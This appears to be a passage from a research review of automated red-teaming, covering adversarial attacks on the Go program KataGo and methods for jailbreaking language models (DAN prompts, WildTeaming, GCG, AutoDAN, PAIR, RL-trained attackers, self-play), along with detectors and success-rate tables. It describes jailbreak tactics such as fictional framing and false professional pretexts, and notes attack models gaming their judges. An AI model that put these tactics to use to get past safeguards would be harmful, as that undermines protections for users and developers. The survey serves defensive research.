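Nearly all the attackers that worked reliably used rings. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from a version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to make rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that two of the attacks presented as distinct were still ring attacks, and doubted that the particular variant an attacker happened to find was significant. People can treat the ring attacks as one attack, since knowing how to stop one is almost enough to stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variant more or less separately. A tester's coverage figure would therefore depend heavily on whether it counted the ring attacks as one attack or several.

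The variants also differ in how easily people can copy them. Pelrine used the newest ring attack to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third try, but with the previous ring attack he needed more than 20 tries at only 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the gift attack requires more precision the further KataGo searches. An attack that only a machine can carry out may therefore never become common among human players, even if its success rate is high.

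### A board game and a deployed system

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. The program plays far better than any human, each turn offers a limited number of legal moves, and resisting attacks does not conflict with winning ordinary games. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended systems.

Other features of Go favour the attacker. Wang and colleagues could play a million games against an exact copy that never changed, without paying for queries or risking a ban. A company can impose both, and it can also update its system during an attack, which Tseng and colleagues mention as a possible defence. An attacker can get around some of this by training against a freely available system and then attacking the real target. But the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that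 the attack may lose much of its strength in the transfer unless a person works out the principle behind it.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar back-and-forth in a test somewhat closer to working machines. AI programming agents attacked and defended the software of a simulated car and a simulated walking robot for eight rounds. In the driving test, new attacks defeated earlier defences, and later countermeasures partly reversed the losses, though some failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers were targeting the new defence itself. The experiment was run only once for each machine, with the car on a clear 60-metre road and the robot on a three-metre walk, so it is weak evidence of how often either side would win.

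Go's exact rules also give the search a reliable measure of success, but even that measure had to be corrected. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging games to the 900-move limit, where the computer scored the unfinished board. They worried that it would learn to stall in positions that only looked won. At one stage 59% of its games ended this way, and the problem disappeared only after they penalized reaching the limit more than an ordinary defeat. Attacks on chatbots have no final score, so a tester must use a person or another model to judge whether a reply is harmful, which gives a search more opportunities to exploit the judge instead of the target.

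## Jailbreaks collected from users

Records of Go games did not include the ring attack because nobody had tried it. Attacks on chatbots are better documented, since people began to share jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have used these posts, along with logs of ordinary conversations, to build attackers and train filters. Most of the experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024 that are now obsolete, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. Tests from 2026 are a better indication of which tactics still work.

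### How jailbreaks spread and age

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The best-known family, DAN, short for "do anything now", asks the chatbot to play a character with no rules. Almost 80% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

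Grouping the jailbreaks by similar wording produced 131 families. People shared the few large families across seven sources over 208 days on average, whereas the small ones lasted about 42 days. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites that collect prompts about 23 days later. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to those websites, apparently because its users feared detection and had asked one another not to post it publicly. A tester who collects only from public pages will get some attacks months late.

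Shen and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks kept working over time by trying 55 prompts from the large families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow the model to answer. The attack success rate per attempt was 69% on the version from March 2023, 67% in June and only 10% in November. By November, adding one of these jailbreaks made the model less likely to answer. Without one, it answered 42% of the questions, many of which asked for things like legal or financial advice.

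The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included an old jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. The prompts' exact wording had lost effectiveness much faster than their tactics. Rewording them, for example by machine-translating them into Chinese and back or adding typos, raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%.

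A collection of posted jailbreaks also doesn't show how often people used each one. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) estimated this from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. They assumed that half of attackers are novices, who choose a jailbreak in proportion to its votes, and half are experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. Suppose there are only two jailbreaks, one with 900 votes that gains one a day and one with 100 votes that gains nine a day. Novices choose the first 90% of the time and experienced users choose the second 90% of the time, so each jailbreak makes up half of the attacks.

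This is an explicit guess at part of the threat distribution, although votes don't measure use directly and the even split between novices and experts is an assumption. Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks a day from it, added 900 they had checked by hand from Shen and colleagues' collection, and mixed in harmless requests. They trained a detector on the first month of data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

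Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions almost eliminated the decline. At a setting that flagged one harmless request in a thousand, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% without retraining. This worked because new jailbreaks resembled old ones enough for the previous week's detector to label them correctly. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

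### Building attacks from chat logs

Forum posts include only the jailbreaks that people chose to share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Nobody had asked these users to attack anything. The paper's method, WildTeaming, extracts jailbreak tactics from the conversations and combines them into new attacks.

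The researchers first selected single exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. They gave the users' messages to a model with only light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful reply. This step removed direct requests that the model refused, but it also removed failed jailbreaks. The remaining messages are therefore skewed towards tactics that worked on a weak target.

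They then read about 200 of the messages and wrote down 35 tactics. GPT-4 went through the whole set, reduced each message to the plain request behind it and listed the tactics that disguised the request. GPT-4 could add new tactics to the list if it defined them. This produced 105,438 examples of tactics, many of them the same idea in different words.

To remove the duplicates, the researchers converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They grouped definitions whose embeddings were close, which left 5,688 clusters. A typical message combined about six tactics, such as a fictional setting, coded terms or a warning placed before the harmful content. The same procedure produced only 510 clusters from 666 prompts in the collection of Shen and colleagues.

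WildTeaming creates an attack by choosing several tactics at random and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One filter discards rewrites that change what is requested, and another discards those that are no longer harmful. The program replaces each discarded rewrite with a new one and sends the attacks that pass both filters to the target model.

WildTeaming imitates people's tactics but not their wording, and it can combine tactics that no user had put together. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not fully resemble what users write. How well the mix of attacks matches the threat distribution also depends on how tactics are sampled. If every cluster of tactics is equally likely to be drawn, a tactic that one person tried once gets as many tests as the most popular one.

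### Three rivals

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. It looks for the string that maximizes

log p(an opening that agrees to help | the request followed by the string)

because a model that begins by agreeing will often carry on. At each step it uses the gradient to find replacements for single tokens that seem likely to raise this probability, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. This is the method for which Nasr and colleagues counted 256,000 queries. The finished string is usually gibberish, and the search needs access to the model's parameters.

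AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak written by a person. It makes altered copies, scores them using nearly the same probability as GCG, and makes the next round of copies from the highest-scoring ones. The prompts remain readable because they are altered copies of readable ones. AutoDAN needs the probabilities of the model's outputs, so it cannot attack a system that returns only text.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the answer gives the harmful help requested. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the result to revise the prompt, and the process repeats until a prompt succeeds or the attempts reach a limit. PAIR needs only the target's text output, so it works on commercial chatbots. Its attacker starts over with each request, while attackers trained by reinforcement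 learning retain what they learned from earlier ones.

### The comparison on HarmBench

Jiang and colleagues compared the four methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The success rate in the table is the share of requests for which the method's chosen attack worked. The variety score is based on 30 attempts per request. It averages the share of requests for which the method found at least one successful attack, the share for which it found at least two different ones, and so on up to five. Two attacks count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75.

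| Target | Method | Success rate per request | Queries to first success | Variety score | Clusters of tactics used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | WildTeaming | 93.1% | 2.8 | 88.1% | 55 |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 94.3% | 3.6 | 59.5% | 27 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 89.3% | – | 19.4% | 36 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 89.9% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | WildTeaming | 92.5% | 7.1 | 65.8% | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 88.7% | 6.7 | 61.2% | 26 |
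| GPT-4 | WildTeaming | 79.9% | 8.6 | 60.1% | 39 |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 78.6% | 9.6 | 44.9% | 29 |

Vicuna-7B is a small open model. Results on three other open models were similar, except that GCG succeeded on only 52% of requests against one of them. GCG has no variety score because running 30 attacks on a single request would have taken about 15 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

WildTeaming and PAIR had about the same ordinary success rate. WildTeaming's advantage was in variety, but the measures of variety favour it to some extent. It draws new tactics for every attempt, whereas PAIR revises its previous prompt, which tends to produce a similar one. Counting clusters of tactics also favours a method that builds its attacks from those clusters. Using more clusters doesn't guarantee more varied attacks. AutoDAN used more than PAIR, yet its attacks were almost copies of one another, with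 an average similarity of 0.97. They descended from long human-written prompts that already combined many tactics.

When Jiang and colleagues compared all successful attacks across all requests, WildTeaming and PAIR had nearly the same average similarity, 0.527 and 0.530 on Vicuna-7B. They differed only among attacks on the same request, where the figures were 0.72 for WildTeaming and 0.79 for PAIR. Still, a developer who wants to repair a system needs several different attacks on the same request, which is roughly what the variety score measures. WildTeaming used one tactic in every attack because PAIR relied on it, but that tactic doesn't account for all of WildTeaming's lead, since it still scored 80.5% against PAIR's 56.1% in a smaller trial without that rule.

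AutoDAN's variety score was between 19.4% and 20.0% on the four open models. A method that finds one attack for every request and never a second scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5, or 20%. Starting from a record of human attacks did not prevent this mode collapse when AutoDAN's search rewarded only the chance of success.

The comparison therefore did not cleanly separate imitation from optimization. AutoDAN starts its search from a human record, and WildTeaming adds a little search to its records by trying several attacks and having a judge pick one. Even PAIR's instructions included a known human tactic. No measure in the comparison accounted for how often people use an attack, so the method with the most variety did not necessarily have the most coverage.

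A training experiment is better evidence that the mined tactics resembled real attacks. Jiang and colleagues used WildTeaming to generate a large set of training examples, then tested the resulting models on DAN-type jailbreaks that users had written in 2023. A model trained without safety examples failed on 66% of them. Training on plain harmful and harmless requests lowered this to 44%, and adding the composed attacks lowered it to 14%. Training on older public safety data instead lowered it only to 27%, even though that data included prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection.

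### Filters that learn from a few examples

Developers can also imitate an attack after it has succeeded. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through, and proposes watching for new ones and quickly blocking each whole class. A language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarizes its strategy and writes similar attacks that ask for other kinds of harm. The researchers generated 1,000 of these variants per strategy and used them, along with harmless requests, to build a filter.

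The tests covered six published jailbreak strategies, including one that hides requests in a cipher, one that leads up to a request over several messages, and PAIR. They also included an unseen variant of each strategy, such as Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. The best defense retrained a small language model that screens incoming prompts. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the strategies seen and more than 15 on the unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

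In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules. These did nearly as well on the strategies seen but much worse on the variants, presumably because they matched wording more than strategy. Generating more variants of each observed attack greatly improved the retrained filter, while using a more capable generator helped less.

These results are encouraging for developers who can spot a new jailbreak soon after someone uses it. But the "observed" attacks came from researchers' methods, not from users, and Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants themselves. All of the variants were modifications of known strategies. An attacker who probed the new filter and revised the prompt after each refusal might have found a way around it or switched to a different strategy.

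Piet and colleagues tested such a switch. Their detector, trained on jailbreaks that people had written, caught only 9% of AutoDAN's prompts and 12% of GCG's. The AutoDAN figure is surprising because its search starts from human-written prompts, and it suggests that the search had moved far from the kind of prompt the detector was trained on. They had left optimized attacks out of their data because they considered them rarer, more expensive and harder for most people to carry out. If they were right, the omission did little harm in 2023, but it would have done a great deal if someone had published a working string that anyone could copy.

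They built a second detector that tests what an attack does. When a prompt has drawn a harmful reply, the detector separates the jailbreak from the request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. It caught 40% of AutoDAN's prompts and 59% of GCG's, but was less accurate than the trained detector on the human jailbreaks. Because it can only identify an attack that has already worked, it is more useful for finding new attacks than for blocking them.

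### Test sets that look like attacks

Many evaluations send a model a published list of harmful requests instead of using recorded attacks or searching for new ones. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that two of the most popular lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, do not resemble real attacks. The requests are full of words that openly signal harm, and many are near-duplicates. By their measure, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another.

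They used a language model to remove the giveaway words, either by substituting neutral ones or by moving the scene to a setting such as a game, while keeping the harmful purpose and the details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. When they repeatedly revised the failed prompts, the rate reached at least 90% on every model they studied, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models had evidently resisted the original lists because they recognized the wording, so the low success rates did not show that they would refuse the same requests in other words.

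The claim about real attackers has less support. Drawing on earlier literature, Golchin and Wetter define a real attack as one that hides its purpose, is carefully made and differs from everyday prompts. The records from users only partly fit this definition. DAN prompts openly tell the model to ignore its rules, and people copy successful jailbreaks so often that a realistic sample would contain many near-duplicates. Crude attacks were also common among the phishing pages that got past commercial detectors.

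Their criticism applies most strongly to evaluations that send the requests unchanged. In the WildTeaming comparison, each method disguised the requests first. Even so, a list with many versions of the same request gives that request too much weight.

### Searching beyond the known tactics

Newer search methods can write and test attack software as well as prompts. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave an AI programming agent a program containing nine known jailbreak techniques. In each round, the agent edited the program, ran it against target models and kept the change if the score improved. Success rate made up 60% of the score, and measures of variety and breadth made up the other 40%.

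One experiment, with GPT-4.1 as the target, varied how much the agent could change. The attack success rate per attempt in the later rounds averaged 46% when the agent could adjust only settings, such as how often to use each of the nine techniques. It averaged 64% when the agent could also add new techniques written as templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The settings-only version, which is close to the reweighting of recorded strategies in the invented example with Strategy D, soon stopped improving. The unrestricted agent wrote eight new attack generators. Most of them combined known techniques in the form of official documents, so they were new more in combination and form than in tactics.

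Gautam and colleagues then saved 200 of the attacks as a test set and tried it on models that the agent had not used during the search. Its average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the best existing set they compared it with, and those sets included WildTeaming's. Developers had had time to train on the older sets, which may explain part of this lead. The new set will be just as fixed once it is published. But creating it and a second set took about 15 hours and $116, so a tester could afford to repeat the search for every new model.

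### Old tactics against Claude models in 2026

In the most recent test in this line of work, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks for 7,826 harmful intents, each a request for a particular kind of harm. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the reply was harmful.

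Static obfuscation applied fixed changes to each request, such as a cipher or DAN-style role-play. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrote the request once, without feedback, using a persuasive framing such as an appeal to authority. The adaptive attacks were PAIR and a tree search that develops several prompts at once and drops the weakest.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
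| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The PAIR results cover only some of the intents. The two adaptive attacks produced 76% of confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5, while static obfuscation almost never worked. The success rates exaggerate this contrast a little, because static obfuscation's rate is per attempt, with six attempts per intent, while tree search's is per intent. But even if all 80 of static obfuscation's successes against Opus 4.8 involved different intents, it would have worked on only 1% of intents.

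Adapting to refusals may not explain the whole difference. Slightly more than half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, when it presumably had little chance to learn from the target. Some of its strength must come from writing a fresh prompt for each intent and trying several. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewrite without any feedback did almost as well as the whole search. Persuasive framings closely resemble the tactics that Jiang and colleagues found in users' conversations, such as giving a false professional reason for asking. Some of these tactics still work on newer models when reworded, although the models block the original texts.

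The study also shows how hard it is to score attacks on chatbots. A quick judge guided each search, and the panel of five then reviewed the attacks that this judge had marked as successful. For PAIR against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of them, so relying on the first judge alone would have produced a success rate more than six times as high. Either much of what the search found only satisfied the judge, or the judge was too lenient.

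Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of its apparent weakness, and tested the models without the monitoring and output filters that a deployed product may have. The averages also give every intent the same weight, although people make some requests far more often than others. This weighting affects the comparison because the models failed on different subjects. Across tree search and persuasion, 46% of attacks on Fable 5.1 that asked for help with psychological manipulation succeeded. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, with a success rate of 27%, compared with zero or nearly zero for both Fable models. The rate an operator would see in use depends on what its own attackers ask for, which can't be learned from a list of intents.

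## Attack models trained by reinforcement learning

An attack model trained by reinforcement learning can build on whatever worked in earlier attempts. The drawback is mode collapse, and much of the research since 2022 has been about avoiding it.

### Four ways to write test questions

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They also used Gopher to write the attacks, which were opening questions meant to draw an offensive reply. The classifier that judged the replies was trained on conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. The same conversations supplied 2,598 human-written opening questions for comparison.

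With prompting alone, Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. In prompting with examples, five of the 500,000 questions were added to the prompt, with a strong preference for those that had drawn offensive replies. A question with the highest possible score was e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked as one with the lowest. In supervised learning, Gopher was trained on the successful questions. The resulting model was then trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for drawing offensive replies and penalized it for straying from its starting point.

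| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Prompting with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
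| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The first column is the attack success rate per attempt, and the last is a measure of variety. Variety fell each time the success rate rose. A small change in the penalty tripled the success rate, but at the lowest penalty 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attack model had learned to generate questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

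At the highest penalty, reinforcement learning did slightly better than the paid people, but its questions were somewhat less varied. A much smaller version of Gopher matched the paid people without further training. Prompted with examples chosen even more strictly, it succeeded 13.4% of the time, and its questions were more varied than theirs. Only reinforcement learning far exceeded the human success rate.

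People and models also found different failures. Over a third of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most a fifth of those from the large model. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies to the generated questions, 37 never appeared in the human conversations. Some of that difference is probably due to volume, since the model wrote half a million questions.

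None of the four methods learned to attack from records of real attackers. Questions generated by prompting alone resemble small talk, so they mostly test whether the chatbot will offend someone who meant no harm. That risk is real, but it differs from the risk posed by a user who tries to provoke the chatbot.

### Why success alone narrows the attacks

Suppose an attack model can produce two attacks, A and B. A works 50% of the time and B works 40% of the time, and the model starts by using each equally often. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies an attack's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. The ratio of A to B therefore grows by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 per round. A makes up 90% of attacks after 10 rounds and 99% after 20.

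The average success rate has risen only from 45% to 50%, but the attacker now uses nearly all its attempts on A. As a result, the test almost never includes B, which still works 40% of the time, and the attacker is also less likely to find a third attack.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues added rewards for prompts that differ from earlier ones. If each attack in the example earns a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − its current share), training settles at 75% A and 25% B, where both earn 0.55 (0.5 + 0.05 for A and 0.4 + 0.15 for B).

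Their method has one bonus for new word sequences and another for new meanings. The second compares the embedding of a prompt with those of all earlier prompts and rewards a low average similarity. Zhao and colleagues found that this bonus becomes less useful as the history grows. For example, suppose the history has 99 prompts about one topic and one about another, with a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. A second prompt about the rarer topic has an average similarity of only 0.01, so it counts as almost entirely new even if it copies the earlier one. Zhao and colleagues' method, DiveR-CT, compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history. The copy has a similarity of 1 to its closest neighbour, so it gets no novelty bonus.

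DiveR-CT also requires the attacker to keep its average harm score above a fixed threshold, and otherwise mainly rewards variety. The weight on this requirement rises when the attacks miss the threshold and falls when they exceed it. If the requirement in the example is 45% success, the even split between A and B already meets it, so training does not push the attacker to abandon B.

Zhao and colleagues report that, at several levels of attack success, DiveR-CT produced more varied prompts than Hong and colleagues' method, and that target models trained on these prompts became more resistant. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the older method's success rate fell drastically because its reward weights were fixed, while DiveR-CT could raise the weight on success as needed.

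Both methods let the attacker choose what harm to ask for, so it can earn a novelty reward just by changing the subject. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of what to ask for from the choice of how to ask for it. Its system automatically generates goals and a reward for each, then trains the attacker over several attempts at the same goal. It rewards attempts that differ from one another, measured after removing the part of the embedding that reflects the goal.

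*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this removal matters. In one comparison, prompts that made the same request with different tactics had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with only 0.35 for prompts that used the same tactic for different requests. A variety score based on ordinary embeddings therefore mostly measures how many subjects the attacker raised, rather than how many ways it has of getting past a refusal.

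### Retraining the target

Another remedy is to change the target instead of the attacker's reward. If the developer in the example trains the target until A works only 5% of the time, the ratio of A to B shrinks by a factor of eight per round, and A's share falls from 99% to 14% in three rounds.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The attacker was a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of maximizing the reward. Its target proportions are those of the exact solution for combining imitation and optimization, with a general-purpose language model in place of recorded attacks. The attacker still collapsed, though in principle it should not have. For instance, it wrote one request after another for somebody's home address.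 It can match the right proportions only among the kinds of prompt it tries, and it seldom tries other kinds once it has found some that work.

Active Attacks interrupts training at regular intervals. The target generates refusals to the prompts that have worked and is trained on those refusals. The developer resets the attacker to its original state and clears its record of recent attempts, because otherwise it would keep repeating the same kinds of attack. The developer also collects all the successful prompts and uses them at the end to train the final target.

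Yun and colleagues trained targets on each method's prompts and measured how often they resisted attacks from the various automated methods. Untrained targets resisted 39.6% of attempts. Targets trained on prompts from reinforcement learning resisted 81.5% without a novelty reward and 82.9% with one, a difference well within the variation between runs. Targets trained on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet resisted 91.0%, and those trained on prompts from Active Attacks, which used about 6% more computation than the GFlowNet, resisted 99.7%.

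The new attacker also succeeded in 31.28% of attempts against a target trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded in 0.07% against a target trained on the new attacker's prompts. This is good evidence that the new prompts included nearly everything the older method could find and much that it couldn't. Since all the attacks in the test came from automated methods, the 99.7% figure is weak evidence about attacks that people write.

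### An imitating attacker beside a trained one

In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an imitation method and reinforcement learning in the same experiment. Their attack model writes strategies, which are short instructions for rewording any harmful request, and another model applies them. They trained the attack model on half of HarmBench's standard requests and tested it on the other half, against 16 open models.

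The imitation method trained the attack model on its own successes, not on attacks by people. The researchers gave the model a few examples, had it write strategies, and trained it on about 3,000 that succeeded. This resembles Perez and colleagues' supervised learning, and the result can't show how well an attacker trained on human records would have done.

AUTO-RT adds two features to ordinary reinforcement learning. It ends an attempt early, with a penalty, if the strategy repeats earlier ones or the reworded request no longer means the same thing as the original. It also gives partial credit for attacks that work on a deliberately weakened copy of the target. An attack scores 0 if it fails on the copy, 1 if it works only on the copy and 2 if it also works on the real target. If attacks succeed once in 1,000 attempts on the real target and once in 20 on the copy, 1,000 attempts yield about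 50 scores above zero instead of one.

After the first round, Liu, Zhou and colleagues defended each target against the strategies used so far and attacked again. The table gives averages over the 16 targets. Similarity is measured between strategies from the same method, so a lower figure means more variety.

| Method | Success per attempt | Similarity | Success after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
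| Prompting with examples | 21% | 0.73 | 8% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 23% | 0.87 | 6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22% | 0.57 | 16% |
| AUTO-RT | 38% | 0.52 | 38% |
| Jailbreak templates from users | 37% | 0.36 | 13% |
| AutoDAN | 55% | 0.86 | 18% |

In the first round, imitation did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning and was ahead on 11 of the 16 targets. But its strategies were so alike that a defence against some of them stopped most of the rest. In the second round, reinforcement learning was ahead on 12 targets. AUTO-RT had the highest success of the four generated methods on 13 targets in the first round, and on average the defence did not reduce its success.

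The user templates came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. They worked about as often as AUTO-RT's strategies and were more varied, but their success rate fell by almost two-thirds after the defence. This comparison is unfair to human attackers because the templates were fixed, but the people who wrote them could have revised them after a patch.

Two features of the measurements also help AUTO-RT. The success rate for generated strategies is averaged over the 100 that did best on the test requests, which favours any method that can write thousands and keep the best. The second-round figure is hard to interpret. On R2D2, a model hardened by training against attacks, AUTO-RT's success rate rose from 12% to 42% after the defence. A defence should not make a model easier to attack, so the increase is probably partly due to the additional search. With early stopping but no weakened copy,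 the average likewise rose from 25% to 38%.

### One model on both sides

Active Attacks retrains the target from time to time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as attacker and target, so both change at every step. The model rewrites a plain request as an attack and then answers the attack, and another model judges the result. Half of the requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the target refuses one of these, so the target can't win by refusing everything.

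The method relies on an argument from game theory. The defender can always refuse, which is assumed to score zero. At an equilibrium, the attacker is using its best attack and the defender could get zero by refusing, so no attack can push the defender's score below zero. This means no attack would draw a reply that the judge scores as harmful. However, training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

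To see which tactics the attackers used, Liu, Jiang and colleagues took about 250 attacks from the self-play model and 248 from an attacker trained alone against a fixed target. Both attackers had rewritten the same requests. GPT-4o labeled each attack with its most prominent tactic, chosen from the 35 that WildTeaming's researchers had written down from users' conversations.

The attacker trained alone used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story or setting, for 214 of its 248 attacks (86.3%). It had also begun to cheat, since only about 60% of its rewritten requests stayed harmful or harmless like the originals. The attacker trained through self-play used this tactic for 27.6% of its attacks. It played down the request in 29.8%, left the harm implied in 24.4%, gave the request a moral justification in 10.7% and used coded language in 6.7%.

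Liu, Jiang and colleagues summarize the spread with the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where

H = − the sum over all tactics of (share × log₂ share)

Four equally common tactics give H = 2 and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the lone attacker. Self-play was clearly more varied, but five tactics made up 99% of its attacks and the other 30 hardly appeared. Assigning only one tactic to each attack may hide some variety, since a single message can combine several.

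### Rewarding neglected tactics

Song and colleagues directly reward the use of different tactics. CoFiBreak's attacker writes a group of multi-message attacks for the same request, and a language model labels the tactics in each message. An attack gets a higher reward if its tactics are rare in the group. If one tactic makes up 80% of the tactics used in the group and another makes up 20%, an attack that uses only the first gets −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and an attack that uses only the second gets −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Another reward favours new personas, settings and formats, with novelty measured after removing the request's own contribution to the embedding.

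Only attacks that exceed a threshold of success can earn these novelty rewards. In a trial on 30 requests, setting the threshold to zero let the attacker collect rewards for novel attacks that failed. The variety score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate per attempt fell from 67% to 41%.

The most useful comparison for CoFiBreak is with SEMA, an earlier attacker with nearly the same reward for success but none for variety. Both were trained against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and Song and colleagues replayed the resulting attacks unchanged on other models. On HarmBench, both succeeded on 98.1% of requests against the Llama model within ten attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak succeeded on 52.8% of requests and SEMA on 24.5%. Against GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak succeeded on 35.2% and SEMA on 23.3%, although SEMA did better against that model on AdvBench, the list that supplied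 CoFiBreak's training requests.

Song and colleagues then classified the successful attacks with a separate list of 397 finer tactics. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many different tactics as SEMA, depending on the target. Weaknesses also differed between targets. Fictional settings worked most often on GPT-5-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for instructions one step at a time. The ten most common tactics made up only about half of the successful uses on each target. An attacker that has narrowed to the tactics that work on one model will therefore miss many of another model's weaknesses, which is a good reason to want variety even without knowing what real attackers do.

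### Does variety improve coverage?

None of these measures of variety accounts for how often people use each kind of attack. Suppose 60% of real attacks use role-play and 40 rarer tactics account for 1% each. Testing role-play alone covers 60% of real attacks, while testing all 40 rarer tactics covers only 40%.

The self-play experiment includes a more direct check. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested their trained models on DAN-type jailbreaks that users had written and on WildJailbreak, the attacks that WildTeaming composed from users' tactics. The table compares self-play with ordinary safety training on a static attack set. Both versions include extra training to preserve the model's conversational ability. The figures are attack success rates per attempt, so lower is safer.

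| Target | WildJailbreak, static training | WildJailbreak, self-play | User jailbreaks, static training | User jailbreaks, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

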